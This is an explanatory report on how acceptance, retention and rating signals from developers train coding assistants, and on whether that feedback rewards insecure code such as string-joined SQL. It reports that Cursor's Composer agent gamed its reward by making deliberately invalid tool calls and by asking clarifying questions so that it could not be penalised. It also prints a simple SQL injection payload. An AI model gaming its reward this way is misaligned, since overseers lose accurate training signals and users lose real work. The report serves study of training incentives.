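# Why developers accept insecure AI code suggestions, and what this means for training assistants on their feedback

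## What developer feedback is and how it can train a coding assistant

A coding assistant is an AI system that completes code, answers programming questions or edits a whole project as an agent. User feedback consists of developers' reactions to its output, such as accepting or ignoring a suggestion, keeping the code or deleting it later, pressing a thumbs-down button, or complaining in the chat. A rating is explicit feedback because the developer meant it as a judgement, while accepting or deleting code is implicit feedback because the developer was just doing their work. Some companies that build assistants now train the next version of the model on records of these reactions. This matters for security because a developer who accepts code has usually seen that it works but may never have asked whether someone could attack it.

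Suppose a developer is building a customer search for a shop's website and asks for a function that finds customers by surname. The assistant offers this, in Python:

```python
def find_customers(db, surname):
    query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The function joins the surname to a piece of SQL, the language programs use to query databases. The developer tries it with "Smith", sees a list of people with that surname, and accepts the suggestion.

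Now a visitor types `x' OR 'a'='a` into the search box. The quotation mark after the x closes the surname early, and the database receives this:

```sql
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
```

Since 'a' always equals 'a', every row matches, and the visitor gets the whole customer table. A flaw that an attacker can exploit is called a vulnerability. This one is SQL injection, number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of flaw types. The catalogue's entry, MITRE's *CWE-89*, describes the same attack and also explains that on database servers that run several statements in one call, the attacker can append a command that deletes the table's contents.

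The safe version is no longer:

```python
def find_customers(db, surname):
    query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (surname,)).fetchall()
```

This is a parameterised query. The query's text goes to the database with a question mark in place of the surname, and the surname goes separately, as a value. Whatever the visitor types, the database only compares it with surnames. Developers still have to make this repair in real products. *AuraForge* (2026), a paper on training coding agents to write secure code, describes an example from NocoBase, a platform for building applications without writing code. NocoBase used to paste record keys into its SQL (CVE-2026-41640), and the fix replaced them with placeholders.

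The two functions return the same rows for "Smith", but the joined query fails with a syntax error for "O'Reilly" because the apostrophe ends the surname early. A developer who happens to test a name with an apostrophe will see the error, though it will look like an ordinary bug.

SQL injection is a textbook example, used here because the secure and insecure versions both fit in three lines, but current models seldom write the insecure one. Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, collected code for common security-sensitive tasks from nine open-weight models and found string-joined SQL in none of the models' samples, compared with 12% of human answers from Stack Overflow. The samples were small and the detectors were simple text patterns. Veracode, which sells security testing, reported worse results in its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). Models passed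 83% of its SQL injection tasks and 15% of its tasks on cross-site scripting, where an attacker plants a script in a page that other people view.

### From an acceptance to a changed model

Acceptance is the developer's act of adding a suggestion to the code, which first registers as an event in the editor. Microsoft's *Interface InlineCompletionsProvider&lt;T&gt;*, documentation for people who connect suggestion tools to a code editor, lists a call for when a suggestion appears and another for partial acceptance, which includes the number of characters accepted. Another call is made when the suggestion is no longer in use and includes the reason, such as acceptance or rejection.

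The company that runs the assistant can store this event together with the suggestion and the code around it. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has used the outputs that individual Copilot users accept or modify, and their thumbs up or down, for training unless they opt out. For the customer search, the record would hold the surrounding file, the joined query and the outcome "accepted". It would not show what happens when a visitor types a quotation mark into the search, because no visitor has done so yet.

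The company can use many such records to compute an acceptance rate, the share of shown suggestions that developers accept. If it checks the project again later, it can also measure retention, or whether the accepted code is still there.

Training needs a number for each record, called the reward. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a simplified version of the reward for Tab, the completion model in the Cursor editor. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. Under that rule, the joined query earns 0.75, and the parameterised query would have earned the same if the model had offered it and the developer had accepted it. The training program then adjusts the model's weights so that outputs with high rewards become more probable in similar contexts. One acceptance barely changes the weights, but Tab handles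 over 400 million requests a day, so small changes can add up.

### The basic terms in notation

Write x for the context, meaning the developer's request and the code around it, and y for what the assistant produces.

The label v(x, y) is 1 if output y contains a vulnerability in context x, and 0 if it does not. An acceptance log does not contain this label, so someone has to add it by reading the code, attacking it, or running a static analyser, which searches code for suspected flaws without executing it.

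The policy, π(y | x), is the model under training, treated as a rule that gives each possible output y a probability for input x. If π(joined query | x) = 0.1, the assistant offers the joined query one time in ten.

The reward r(x, y) is a number assigned to an output y in its context x. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard set-up, in which a whole completion gets a single reward. If a developer accepts a forty-line completion with one unsafe line, that line is rewarded along with the other thirty-nine.

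A reward model, written r̂(x, y), is a second model that predicts people's judgements, so that training can score outputs nobody has judged. Engineers usually fit it to pairs of outputs where a person preferred one, and it learns to score the preferred output higher. An acceptance is weaker evidence than such a pair. The developer of the customer search accepted the joined query without being shown the parameterised one, so the acceptance doesn't record a preference between them. Acceptances provide a comparison only when the logs cover many developers who saw different suggestions in similar contexts. Some systems skip the reward model and use the recorded action directly, as in the Tab example.

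Preference-based training makes the policy π more likely to produce outputs that people chose or rated well. It does this by adjusting π to maximise the average of r(x, y), or of r̂(x, y) when a reward model is used instead.

Left alone, this maximisation tends to go wrong, because a reward model has errors and the policy may come to exploit them, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. The usual brake is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. With π₀ for the model before training, the goal becomes:

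maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

As Lambert notes, a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. If a model at first offered the joined and the parameterised query equally often and now offers the joined one nine times in ten, the divergence on that prompt is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.037. The penalty would be the same if the model had moved to offering the parameterised query nine times in ten, so it slows change in either direction, regardless of which query is safer.

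### Secure behaviour that training can add or remove

"Trainable safety" here means secure behaviour, such as writing parameterised queries, that a model learns through training and can lose through further training.

One way to try to teach a model to write secure code is to reward it for doing so. The reward in *SecureCodeRL* (2026) combines test results with a penalty for whatever Bandit, a static analyser for Python, flags. Training can also make a model's code less secure unintentionally. In *SoK*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) further trained two open models on online comments that contained no code, then had them solve short Python problems. The rate of vulnerabilities rose by 16% relative to the starting model after training on harmless comments, and by 34% after training on toxic ones. The models solved at least as many problems as before. Part of the vulnerability count came from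 Pylint, a general code checker, so some of the rise may reflect untidier code rather than more exploitable code.

Further training can also weaken a model's refusals. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that two small models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, complied with more harmful requests after further training on harmless data, including code, and treats the loss as a kind of forgetting. Neither experiment used developers' feedback, but they show that a model can lose secure behaviour while still doing its job well. An acceptance rate would be least likely to reveal this kind of loss.

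Secure behaviour takes several forms, and they ask very different things of the developer.

| Behaviour | In the customer search | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a safe function | Passes the surname as a parameter | Almost none |
| Adding a check | Confirms that the person searching may see customer records | More lines to read, and an error if the permission is missing |
| Warning | Points out that the surname comes from a public web form | Reading time, at every warning |
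| Asking a question | Asks who will be able to run the search before writing it | A reply to write and a wait for the code |
| Refusing | Declines a request for the joined version | No code of the kind requested |

The right-hand column describes friction, meaning the extra time, reading, errors or interruptions that a secure behaviour causes. People also pay less attention to a warning each time it comes back, which is called habituation. A secure default avoids much of this because the safe option applies unless someone deliberately changes it. Parameterising every query without comment is one such default for an assistant.

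An assistant may also be able to do something but do it mainly when asked. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) found that Copilot was more likely to write secure code or give useful security advice when the prompt contained specific security instructions. Most of this report is about what assistants do when the prompt doesn't ask for security.

Training on developer feedback does not always discourage behaviour that interrupts developers. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer, Cursor's agent model, at one point learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalised for code it did not write. The questions did not necessarily make anything safer, and Cursor changed the reward.

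### What feedback would have to distinguish

Anyone who trains on these records first needs to know whether the feedback distinguishes secure from insecure code and, if so, which it favours. In the notation above, they can compare the average reward of outputs with v = 0 and outputs with v = 1 in the same context. A difference creates selection pressure, the tendency of a feedback signal to make one kind of output more or less common after training.

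Feedback on the customer search could favour the safe version, the unsafe version, or neither. If developers accept both versions equally often, the feedback contains no information about the flaw. If a customer named O'Reilly breaks the search and the developer deletes the joined query, a reward based on retention favours the safe version. If the assistant adds a permission check that throws an error during the first test, the developer may discard the whole suggestion and accept one without the check.

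Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) argues that unit tests and user acceptance miss security because secure and insecure code both work on typical inputs. This is plausible as a general account, and *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) gives it some support, since the developers it studied were about as confident in security-sensitive AI code as in boilerplate. But the argument does not cover every feedback signal. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a Copilot commit that ran a system command in a way that could have let attackers run their own commands (command injection). A later commit removed that code and gave security as the reason. A reward based on whether code is retained could have captured this correction, which came too late for a reward computed at acceptance.

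Companies have an interest in whether training on developer feedback makes code suggestions more secure, even when they sound confident that it does. GitHub told users that their data would help its models suggest more secure code, but the only specific gain it reported from earlier training on Microsoft employees' data was a higher acceptance rate in several languages. That does not establish whether the suggestions became more secure.

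Whether AI makes code less secure overall is a separate, better-known question, with plenty of evidence. Veracode puts the average security pass rate across models and tasks at 56%, and *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites a benchmark in which roughly half of the working server programs that models wrote were exploitable. User experiments, such as *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023), compare people with and without an assistant. This evidence measures how secure the code is at one time, but not whether training on feedback would make it more or less secure.

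An assistant can write mostly safe code and still receive feedback that favours unsafe code. Suppose it parameterises 95% of its queries and builds the rest by joining strings, and its users accept 30% of the parameterised queries and 33% of the joined ones. Training on acceptance would then favour the unsafe 5%. Suppose another assistant parameterises only half its queries, and its users accept 30% of each kind. Its code is much less safe, but training on acceptance would not favour the unsafe queries.

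An engineer training a coding assistant needs to know how developer feedback affects security to decide whether to reward acceptances alone or add a separate reward for security. An evaluator who must approve the new version needs to know this to choose the tests. For example, if feedback penalises security warnings but doesn't change the assistant's use of parameterised queries, a model that has stopped giving warnings will still pass a test suite made up of SQL tasks.

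## Identifying which developer actions are rewarded

Developer behaviour can change a coding assistant even when it isn't part of the training reward. For example, a company might train its models on other criteria but use acceptance rates to choose which of thirty candidates to release. Anyone who trains or audits an assistant therefore needs a list of every place where developer behaviour has an effect. One way to make the list is to follow a single suggestion from when it appears on screen to the release of the next model, noting what the company records at each step and what that record affects.

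For the customer search, where the developer accepted a query that joins the surname to the SQL, the list might look like this:

| Where behaviour enters | What the company uses | Possible effect of accepting the joined query |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | The code the developer leaves in the file | The joined query becomes an answer for the model to imitate |
| Reward | The acceptance, or a later sign such as retention | The joined query becomes more probable in similar files |
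| Grader or reward model | Past acceptances and dismissals | The grader passes similar queries more often |
| Display filter | The developer's history of accepting | The developer sees more suggestions, safe or not |
| Release decision | Average acceptance for each candidate model | A candidate that writes more joined queries may look better |

With a direct reward, each recorded outcome adjusts the weights, so training can change one narrow habit, such as how the model builds queries. A release decision is a choice between whole models. Choosing one of thirty candidates conveys at most log₂ 30, or about 4.9, bits of information, roughly the equivalent of five yes-or-no answers, which is too little to tune many habits separately. The choice can still do harm if the candidates already differ in security and developers happen to prefer the less secure one, and this harm can build up over successive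 releases.

### A reward for every suggestion: Cursor Tab

Cursor Tab learns from a direct reward. Under the simplified rule described earlier, if p is the chance that the developer accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion has a higher expected reward than showing nothing, which scores 0, only when the probability of acceptance, p, is above 0.25. The expected reward is 0.05 when p is 30%, so the model should show the suggestion, but it falls to −0.05 when p is 20%. Jackson and colleagues chose rewards of 0.75 for an acceptance and −0.25 for a rejection to produce this threshold. For any other threshold t, the designer can set the rewards to 1 − t and −t. The code affects the expected reward only through p, so a secure and an insecure version of the same function differ in expected reward only if developers accept them at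 different rates. The reward Tab actually uses is more complicated, since it also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

Cursor could have left the model alone and put a filter in front of it. Jackson and colleagues cite Parth Thakkar's finding, from 2022, that Copilot had such a filter, a small statistical model with 11 inputs, including the programming language and whether the developer had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing when the score fell below 15%. Cursor preferred to change what the model writes, and used a policy gradient, a method for adjusting a policy towards a higher average reward. In the notation introduced earlier, with J for the average reward:

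∇J = average of r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the weights to make output y more probable. Training moves them that way after a positive reward and the opposite way after a negative one, in proportion to the reward's size. The reward is 0.75 for an acceptance, −0.25 for a rejection and 0 when the model shows nothing. If the model shows its suggestion half the time in some context and developers accept 30% of what they see, 200 requests produce 30 acceptances and 70 rejections. The rewards then total 30 × 0.75 − 70 × 0.25 = 5, which makes the model slightly more likely to show the suggestion. At 20% acceptance the total would be −5, which would make the model slightly less likely to show it.

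The average in the formula must be taken over outputs from the current model. If the previous version joined strings in 10% of its queries and the current one does so in 2%, the old log contains five times too many joined queries to estimate the current model's average reward. Records from the current model are called on-policy data, and Cursor gets them by sending each new checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to users before it computes the next step. Deploying a checkpoint and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours, so a security review the following week comes too late for that step.

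The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures refer to the same volume of requests, developers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and mainly turned down fewer. That helps developers concentrate, but the figures don't measure whether the accepted code became safer. Withholding suggestions can also do harm. If developers accept a proposed repair to an old unsafe query only one time in five, the repair falls below the threshold and isn't shown.

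### Feedback on an agent's work: Composer

Composer, Cursor's agent, edits several files and runs commands, so no single keypress shows whether it did well. Cursor trains it mostly in simulated coding environments. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases, continued pretraining followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. Cursor adds training on live users, which it calls real-time RL, to this kind of training.

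In each cycle of real-time RL, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint, turns users' responses into rewards, and updates the weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including CursorBench, its own benchmark of software engineering tasks, and releases the checkpoint if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. Jackson and colleagues name no suite other than CursorBench, so it is unclear from their account whether a loss of secure behaviour would stop a release.

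In an A/B test, a company gives a candidate model to randomly chosen users and compares them with users of the existing model. In such tests for Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Cursor has said that part of Composer's reward derives from the model's edits, but it has not published the formula. An auditor should therefore list edit retention and user dissatisfaction as release measures, and ask Cursor whether it also uses them as rewards.

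Composer learned to exploit the reward in two ways, both of which relied on an outcome that carried no penalty. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, meaning a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not bring a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Asking the clarifying questions described earlier avoided a negative reward in much the same way. The incentive to ask them never reversed and would have made the editing rate fall steeply if Cursor had not noticed the problem through monitoring.

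Tab's reward is deliberately zero when the model makes no suggestion, which teaches the model when not to make one. Composer's designers had left zeros in their reward that they did not intend. Someone checking a feedback reward can look for unintended zeros by listing every way an interaction can end, including endings that drop out of the data, and recording the reward for each.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, because people trying to finish their work notice when something is wrong and in effect report each attempted hack as a bug. This holds for hacks that get in the user's way, such as when Composer stopped editing, which anyone watching the editing rate could see. If Composer had stopped checking permissions instead, the editing rate would have stayed the same, and users might well have had fewer errors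 to complain about.

### Copilot's graders and release tests

GitHub originally tuned Copilot's completions for the highest acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this can favour a high volume of short, simple suggestions. Suppose one model offers ten completions of 10 characters each and developers accept four, while another offers ten of 60 characters each and developers accept three. The first has the higher acceptance rate, 40% against 30%, but developers accept only 40 characters of its code, compared with 180 from the second. GitHub therefore began to optimise for accepted-and-retained characters as well, which are those that developers accept and do not soon delete. Its new completion model raised that measure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

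The training reward was separate from these measures. GitHub rewarded completions for quality (code that compiles and follows the project's style), relevance (staying on task) and helpfulness (saving effort and using modern programming interfaces). An early version learned to pad its completions with comments, so GitHub added penalties for unnecessary commentary. Security was not explicitly one of the three criteria. Rewarding modern interfaces may incidentally improve security, as when a language's maintainers deprecate a function because it is unsafe. It would not help with the customer search, where the joined and parameterised queries call the same up-to-date function.

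For next-edit suggestions, where the model predicts a change near the cursor or further away, GitHub first trained on internal pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues review. The resulting model was too cautious and often did nothing. GitHub then trained on recorded editing sessions from internal volunteers, which worked much better. The switch may also have made the suggestions less secure, because editing sessions, unlike reviewed pull requests, show code before a colleague has had a chance to catch its flaws. GitHub does not discuss this possibility.

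GitHub then used reinforcement learning, with a large reasoning model as the grader. The grading criteria covered whether an edit was correct and whether the developer could easily read the change on screen. GitHub again does not name security among the criteria. It measured acceptance at the end, in A/B tests that also tracked latency and how often developers hid a suggestion. Nearly thirty candidates failed to replace the May 2025 model before one succeeded in November. GitHub published the changes for three releases, each measured against the model then in production. The last column below is the product of the first two, which assumes that the acceptance rate is a share of the suggestions shown.

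| Release (2025) | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

The acceptance rate rose by about a quarter in May and November, but developers accepted no more suggestions than before. As with Tab, the models had mostly stopped making suggestions that people didn't want.

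Copilot's newest inline model brings acceptance back into training, but only indirectly, and no individual acceptance becomes a reward. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes one model for completions, nearby edits and distant edits, trained with a reward of either 1 or 0. Fixed rules give 0 to edits that are malformed or stop the code from compiling. A language model then scores the remaining edits on fourteen criteria, including correctness, necessity and fit with the developer's intent, and edits that score at least 0.8 receive a 1.

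The team did, however, adjust the grader's instructions to better match what developers had done. It ran the grader on recorded situations with known outcomes, such as acceptance and dismissal, and sorted the verdicts by whether they agreed with those outcomes. A coding agent studied samples of both groups and rewrote the instructions. After 24 rounds, the grader wrongly failed 8.4% fewer examples and wrongly passed 1.1% fewer, as judged by the recorded outcomes. If developers had accepted joined queries that the grader failed, each would have counted as a grader mistake, and the agent would have had a reason to loosen the instruction responsible. Because the instructions are ordinary text, an auditor can read what changed between the first round and the last, which nobody can do with a model's weights.

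To decide whether to release a candidate, Microsoft counts suggestions that users accept, dismiss or ignore, characters still present after 30 seconds and after 5 minutes, and users who accept suggestions on at least two different days. A candidate has to achieve its intended improvement without a statistically significant decline in these measures, and engineers can still hold it back based on their own testing. The measures do not include vulnerabilities. They also partly reflect the editor's design. With the model unchanged, preventing ignored suggestions from reappearing cut dismissals per user by 22.4%. GitHub and Microsoft may test for security elsewhere, but an evaluator cannot infer from these measures that a less secure candidate would fail.

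### Training on the code developers keep

Some companies train on the text that ends up in the file instead of on the developer's click to accept a suggestion. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for code completion at Tencent Cloud. When the editor requests a completion, the system records the code before and after the cursor, then tracks the text between them as the developer types, accepts suggestions or rewrites. When the developer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, the system treats the text now in that gap as the correct completion. Another model trims this text to a convenient length, and the completion model is trained to produce it. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

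This method can learn from corrections that an acceptance log would miss. If a developer accepts the joined query and rewrites it with a parameter a minute later, the method trains on the parameterised version. But if they notice nothing and open the next file, it trains on the joined query. Dong and colleagues treat the final code as correct because, they argue, professional users are responsible for the outcome and therefore turn flawed proposals into verified solutions. That assumption is fair for code that visibly fails, but responsibility doesn't help a developer see a flaw they aren't looking for, and the system stops recording edits when they leave the gap.

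*NES* (2025) bases its reward on the developer's own edits. The model proposes an edit, and training compares it with the one the developer made. An exact match earns 1.0, a sufficiently similar edit earns partial credit, and anything else earns −1.0. The developer never has to see the proposal. If the developer builds a query by joining strings, a model that parameterises it receives less reward than one that also joins strings, even though parameterising is safer. Whether this rule rewards secure code therefore depends on how securely developers write, and Rashidi's small comparison of SQL queries showed that they don't always write more securely than models do.

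Augment Code's *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (2024) uses a reward model to turn developers' actions into a training signal. Augment, which makes a coding assistant, trained the reward model on recorded editor states and sequences of text changes, then used it to train its completion model. The company reported a gain as large as it would expect from doubling the model's size. It chose this method because the usual way to collect preferences, showing developers two suggestions side by side, interrupts their coding. Without that step, developers don't directly compare a safe version with an unsafe one.

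### What each signal can reveal, and when

Acceptance is the earliest and most plentiful feedback, but much of its variation has little to do with the code. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers on 12 projects at a large technology company. Developers accepted suggestions more often if they or their project had a history of accepting them. The length of the suggestion and its similarity to the preceding code made no significant difference. A small neural network using mainly these acceptance histories and the editor's version predicted acceptance with 97.3% accuracy. That figure overstates how well the network predicts, because the reported error rates imply that developers accepted only about a tenth of the suggestions, so a program that always predicted rejection would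 be right about 90% of the time. On a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, the network's accuracy was 92.2%.

The study didn't measure correctness or security, so it cannot show that developers ignore them. Jiang and colleagues think the most important factor is how well the code matches what the developer wants, which a log doesn't record. But their result matters for anyone using raw acceptances as rewards, because a developer who accepts nearly everything adds positive rewards to whatever the model writes in their kind of project. Engineers can reduce this effect by subtracting each developer's average reward. For someone who accepts 90% of suggestions, an acceptance counts as only 0.1 above normal and a rejection as 0.9 below it. A grader avoids more of the problem because it can score several answers to the same request. Microsoft used eight per request for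 the first phase of its unified model.

Later signals carry different information, as the customer search illustrates:

| Signal | When it arrives | What it can reveal about the joined query | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Usually within seconds | The developer wanted code like this at first sight | Anything that shows only when the code runs |
| Retention after 30 seconds or 5 minutes | Almost at once | The query failed its first trial and the developer removed it | A flaw that a reviewer finds the next day |
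| Retention after weeks | Too late for a fast training cycle | A reviewer replaced it, or the name O'Reilly broke it | Why the code went, and flaws nobody has found |
| Complaint | In a later message | What went wrong, in the developer's words | Everything the developer has not noticed |
| Rating | Whenever the developer chooses to give one | A deliberate judgement of the answer | Usually the reason, and the views of people who never rate |

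Waiting longer to check whether code was kept gives reviewers and attackers time to find a flaw, but it also makes the signal harder to interpret. A developer may delete a safe query because the shop dropped the feature, and an unsafe query may survive for years because nobody has opened the file. A reward for retention counts an undiscovered vulnerability as a success. Waiting also conflicts with the need for on-policy data, since Cursor's five-hour cycle could replace the checkpoint more than a hundred times before a month's retention is known.

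Of these signals, only complaints routinely come with a reason, though it may be a bad one. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a way to extract rewards from users' replies to a coding assistant. A language model reads each reply and records whether the user's reaction was positive or negative, and separately whether it was fair. A negative reaction can be unfair, as when the user objects even though the assistant followed an instruction correctly. Recording this could protect a useful security check. If the assistant adds a permission check to the customer search and the developer complains that it broke the first test, the model can mark the complaint as unfair, and training can give it less weight. This depends on the model recognising why the check was there, so the method moves the security judgement from the user to the model without guaranteeing that the model makes it well.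 A later section covers what happened when developers trained models on chat reactions.

As agents take on longer jobs, the balance between these signals may shift. Composer's users currently respond within about an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to receive feedback only every few hours or less often, and expect that feedback to be clearer because the user will judge a finished result. A finished result is easier to test as a whole, but it also contains more code that the user has never read.

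### Whose choices count

Companies that reward the same actions can still train different habits in their assistants if they learn from different developers. GitHub's opt-out policy of April 2026 covers the Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ plans and excludes Copilot Business and Enterprise. ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy* adds that student and teacher accounts are exempt. Tenki, a software vendor, cites GitHub's FAQ as also excluding members and outside collaborators of paid organisations, whichever plan they have.

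The excluded developers probably include many who work under mandatory code review and company security rules. If those requirements lead people to reject or repair unsafe suggestions more often, the training data will contain too few of their corrections. This is conjecture, since GitHub's announcements do not compare the groups. The data does include some professional developers, because GitHub already trained on data from Microsoft employees and said it would add data from its own staff.

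According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, GitHub does not train on the stored contents of private repositories, but it can train on prompts, suggestions and snippets from people using Copilot in them. A developer's acceptance of a suggestion in a private repository may therefore become training data while the security fix that follows does not, unless the developer makes the fix with Copilot running. The terms also let GitHub share the data with its affiliates, including Microsoft, for developing AI, and the list of covered products may grow.

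GitHub (2026) announced the main later change on 28 August. From 28 September at the earliest, it would keep chat data from github.com for the life of the account instead of 28 days. The announcement did not change the April rule on whose data GitHub may train on. Longer storage could in principle let GitHub link a suggestion made in a chat to a complaint made months later.

Other companies set different limits on training data. Augment Code said in 2024 that it trained only on data from its own developers and from users who had opted in, and never on customers' proprietary code. Ownership can also make such limits harder to enforce. In 2026, while SpaceX was acquiring Cursor, Cursor's staff looked into whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for AI training, according to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*. An inventory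 that covers only the assistant's own model can miss other models trained on the same records.

A rule about training data does not determine whose choices decide a release. Microsoft runs its A/B tests on a random sample of eligible users of the stable version of VS Code, its code editor. Heavy users also have more influence in most of these systems. If every suggestion produces its own reward, a developer who sees 1,000 suggestions a week has a hundred times the influence of one who sees ten. Microsoft limits this in one of its release measures by counting at most 35,000 retained characters per user.

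## Measuring how often developers accept insecure suggestions

To know how rewarding an assistant for accepted suggestions affects security, a company would need to measure how often developers accept insecure suggestions and how often they accept secure ones on the same tasks. The experiments in this section only come close to measuring these rates.

Researchers have used two main designs. In a comparison experiment, everyone does the same task, some with an assistant and some without, and reviewers count the security flaws in the finished code. In a planted-flaw experiment, the researchers set up an assistant to suggest insecure code and count how many people accept it.

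A comparison experiment can show whether having an assistant makes finished code more or less secure. It can't show how often people accepted insecure suggestions, because the result also depends on how often the assistant made them and on what people would have written alone. Suppose 100 developers each write one function without help, and 30 of them leave a vulnerability in it. Another 100 have an assistant, and for 30 of them its suggestion is insecure. If they accept 80% of suggestions regardless of security, 24 people take insecure code and 56 take secure code. The other 20 write their own, and 6 of them leave a vulnerability. The total is 30, the same as without the assistant. Other habits lead to nearly the same total:

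| Insecure suggestions per 100 | Secure ones accepted | Insecure ones accepted | Flawed functions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 80% | 80% | 30 |
| 30 | 20% | 20% | 30 |
| 50 | 80% | 40% | 32 |

The developers in the first row don't notice bad code at all, while those in the last row are fairly good at spotting it. An experiment comparing groups would find almost no effect in either case, so a null result does not show that developers reject insecure suggestions.

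When researchers plant flaws in an assistant's suggestions, they can measure how often developers accept insecure code, but not how often an ordinary assistant would suggest it. They also can't tell whether developers prefer insecure code unless the experiment includes secure suggestions, because developers who accept 80% of insecure suggestions may accept 80% of secure ones too.

### Early comparisons with Codex and Copilot

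Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, asked 58 students to write a shopping list program in C. Half had an assistant that was modelled on Copilot and ran code-cushman-001, an early OpenAI code model. The students had two weeks to complete 11 functions that add, move, print and save items. In C, the programmer must keep text within the memory reserved for it, so such a program offers many chances for exploitable mistakes. Three of the researchers then read all 58 programs together, without knowing who had used the assistant.

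The study applied a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to check that a treatment's side effects are not much worse than what a patient would have had anyway. The test shows whether the data rule out an increase above a chosen margin. Here the margin was 10% of the unassisted group's rate of critical mistakes, and the data ruled out a larger increase. For example, if unassisted students made 10 critical mistakes per thousand lines, this result would rule out more than 11 in the assisted group.

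In the assisted group's programs, 36% of the bugs were in accepted suggestions and 63% were in code the students typed themselves. These figures don't show how often students accepted insecure suggestions, or whether suggested code was worse than typed code. That comparison depends on how much of each the programs contained. If suggestions supplied half the lines, they had fewer bugs per line than the students' own code. In one direct example of acceptance, a second-year student submitted unchanged the assistant's function for turning an item into text. The function passed the basic tests, but a long enough item name would have overrun the memory reserved for it.

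More worryingly, Perry and colleagues found that people with an AI assistant wrote secure answers less often than people without one on four of the five tasks analysed. They gave 33 people codex-davinci-002, a stronger model, and had 14 others work without it. The participants, mostly students, had two hours for short tasks in Python, JavaScript and C.

Perry and colleagues asked participants to write SQL code that adds a student's name and age to a database. In the paper's text, they report that 36% of assisted participants and 7% of the others wrote queries open to injection. Their summary of the same answers, however, classes 21% of the unassisted participants as insecure, which would be three people instead of one. They describe the assisted group's code overall as significantly less secure. In their regression across all tasks, which adjusts for participants' background, the difference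 has a p-value of 0.056. This means a gap at least that large would turn up about 6% of the time if the assistant made no difference, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for significance.

They also recorded how often participants copied the assistant's output into their editor, which is close to an acceptance rate. On the SQL task, people without security experience copied 25% of outputs and people with it copied 7%. On a digital signature task, the figures were 15% and 17%. Nobody copied anything for the C task, partly because the assistant kept answering in other languages. These rates cover secure and insecure outputs together, so they can't show whether the experienced people were avoiding insecure queries or copying less overall.

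In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2024) had 25 people, mostly graduate students, solve two problems in C: signing a user in and, the harder one, carrying out a file of transactions. Each person used Copilot for only one of the problems. Reviewers scored each working solution from 0 to 100 by how many of the possible security flaws it avoided. The median score for the sign-in problem was 82 with or without Copilot. For the transactions problem it was 54 with Copilot and 42 without, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.36).

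Participants accepted about 84% of Copilot's suggestions, at almost the same rate for both problems, so they rejected about 16 of every 100. Asare and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 40% of Copilot's output was insecure. If that held here, participants accepted at least 24 of every 40 insecure suggestions, or roughly 60%, even if every suggestion they rejected was insecure. The true share of insecure suggestions in these tasks is unknown, and if it was below 16%, the calculation sets no minimum. Participants also edited about a fifth of the suggestions they accepted and may have removed some flaws that way. The researchers tried to trace flaws to particular suggestions but could not, because whether a line was safe often depended on code the participant had yet to write.

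### An assistant built to suggest insecure code

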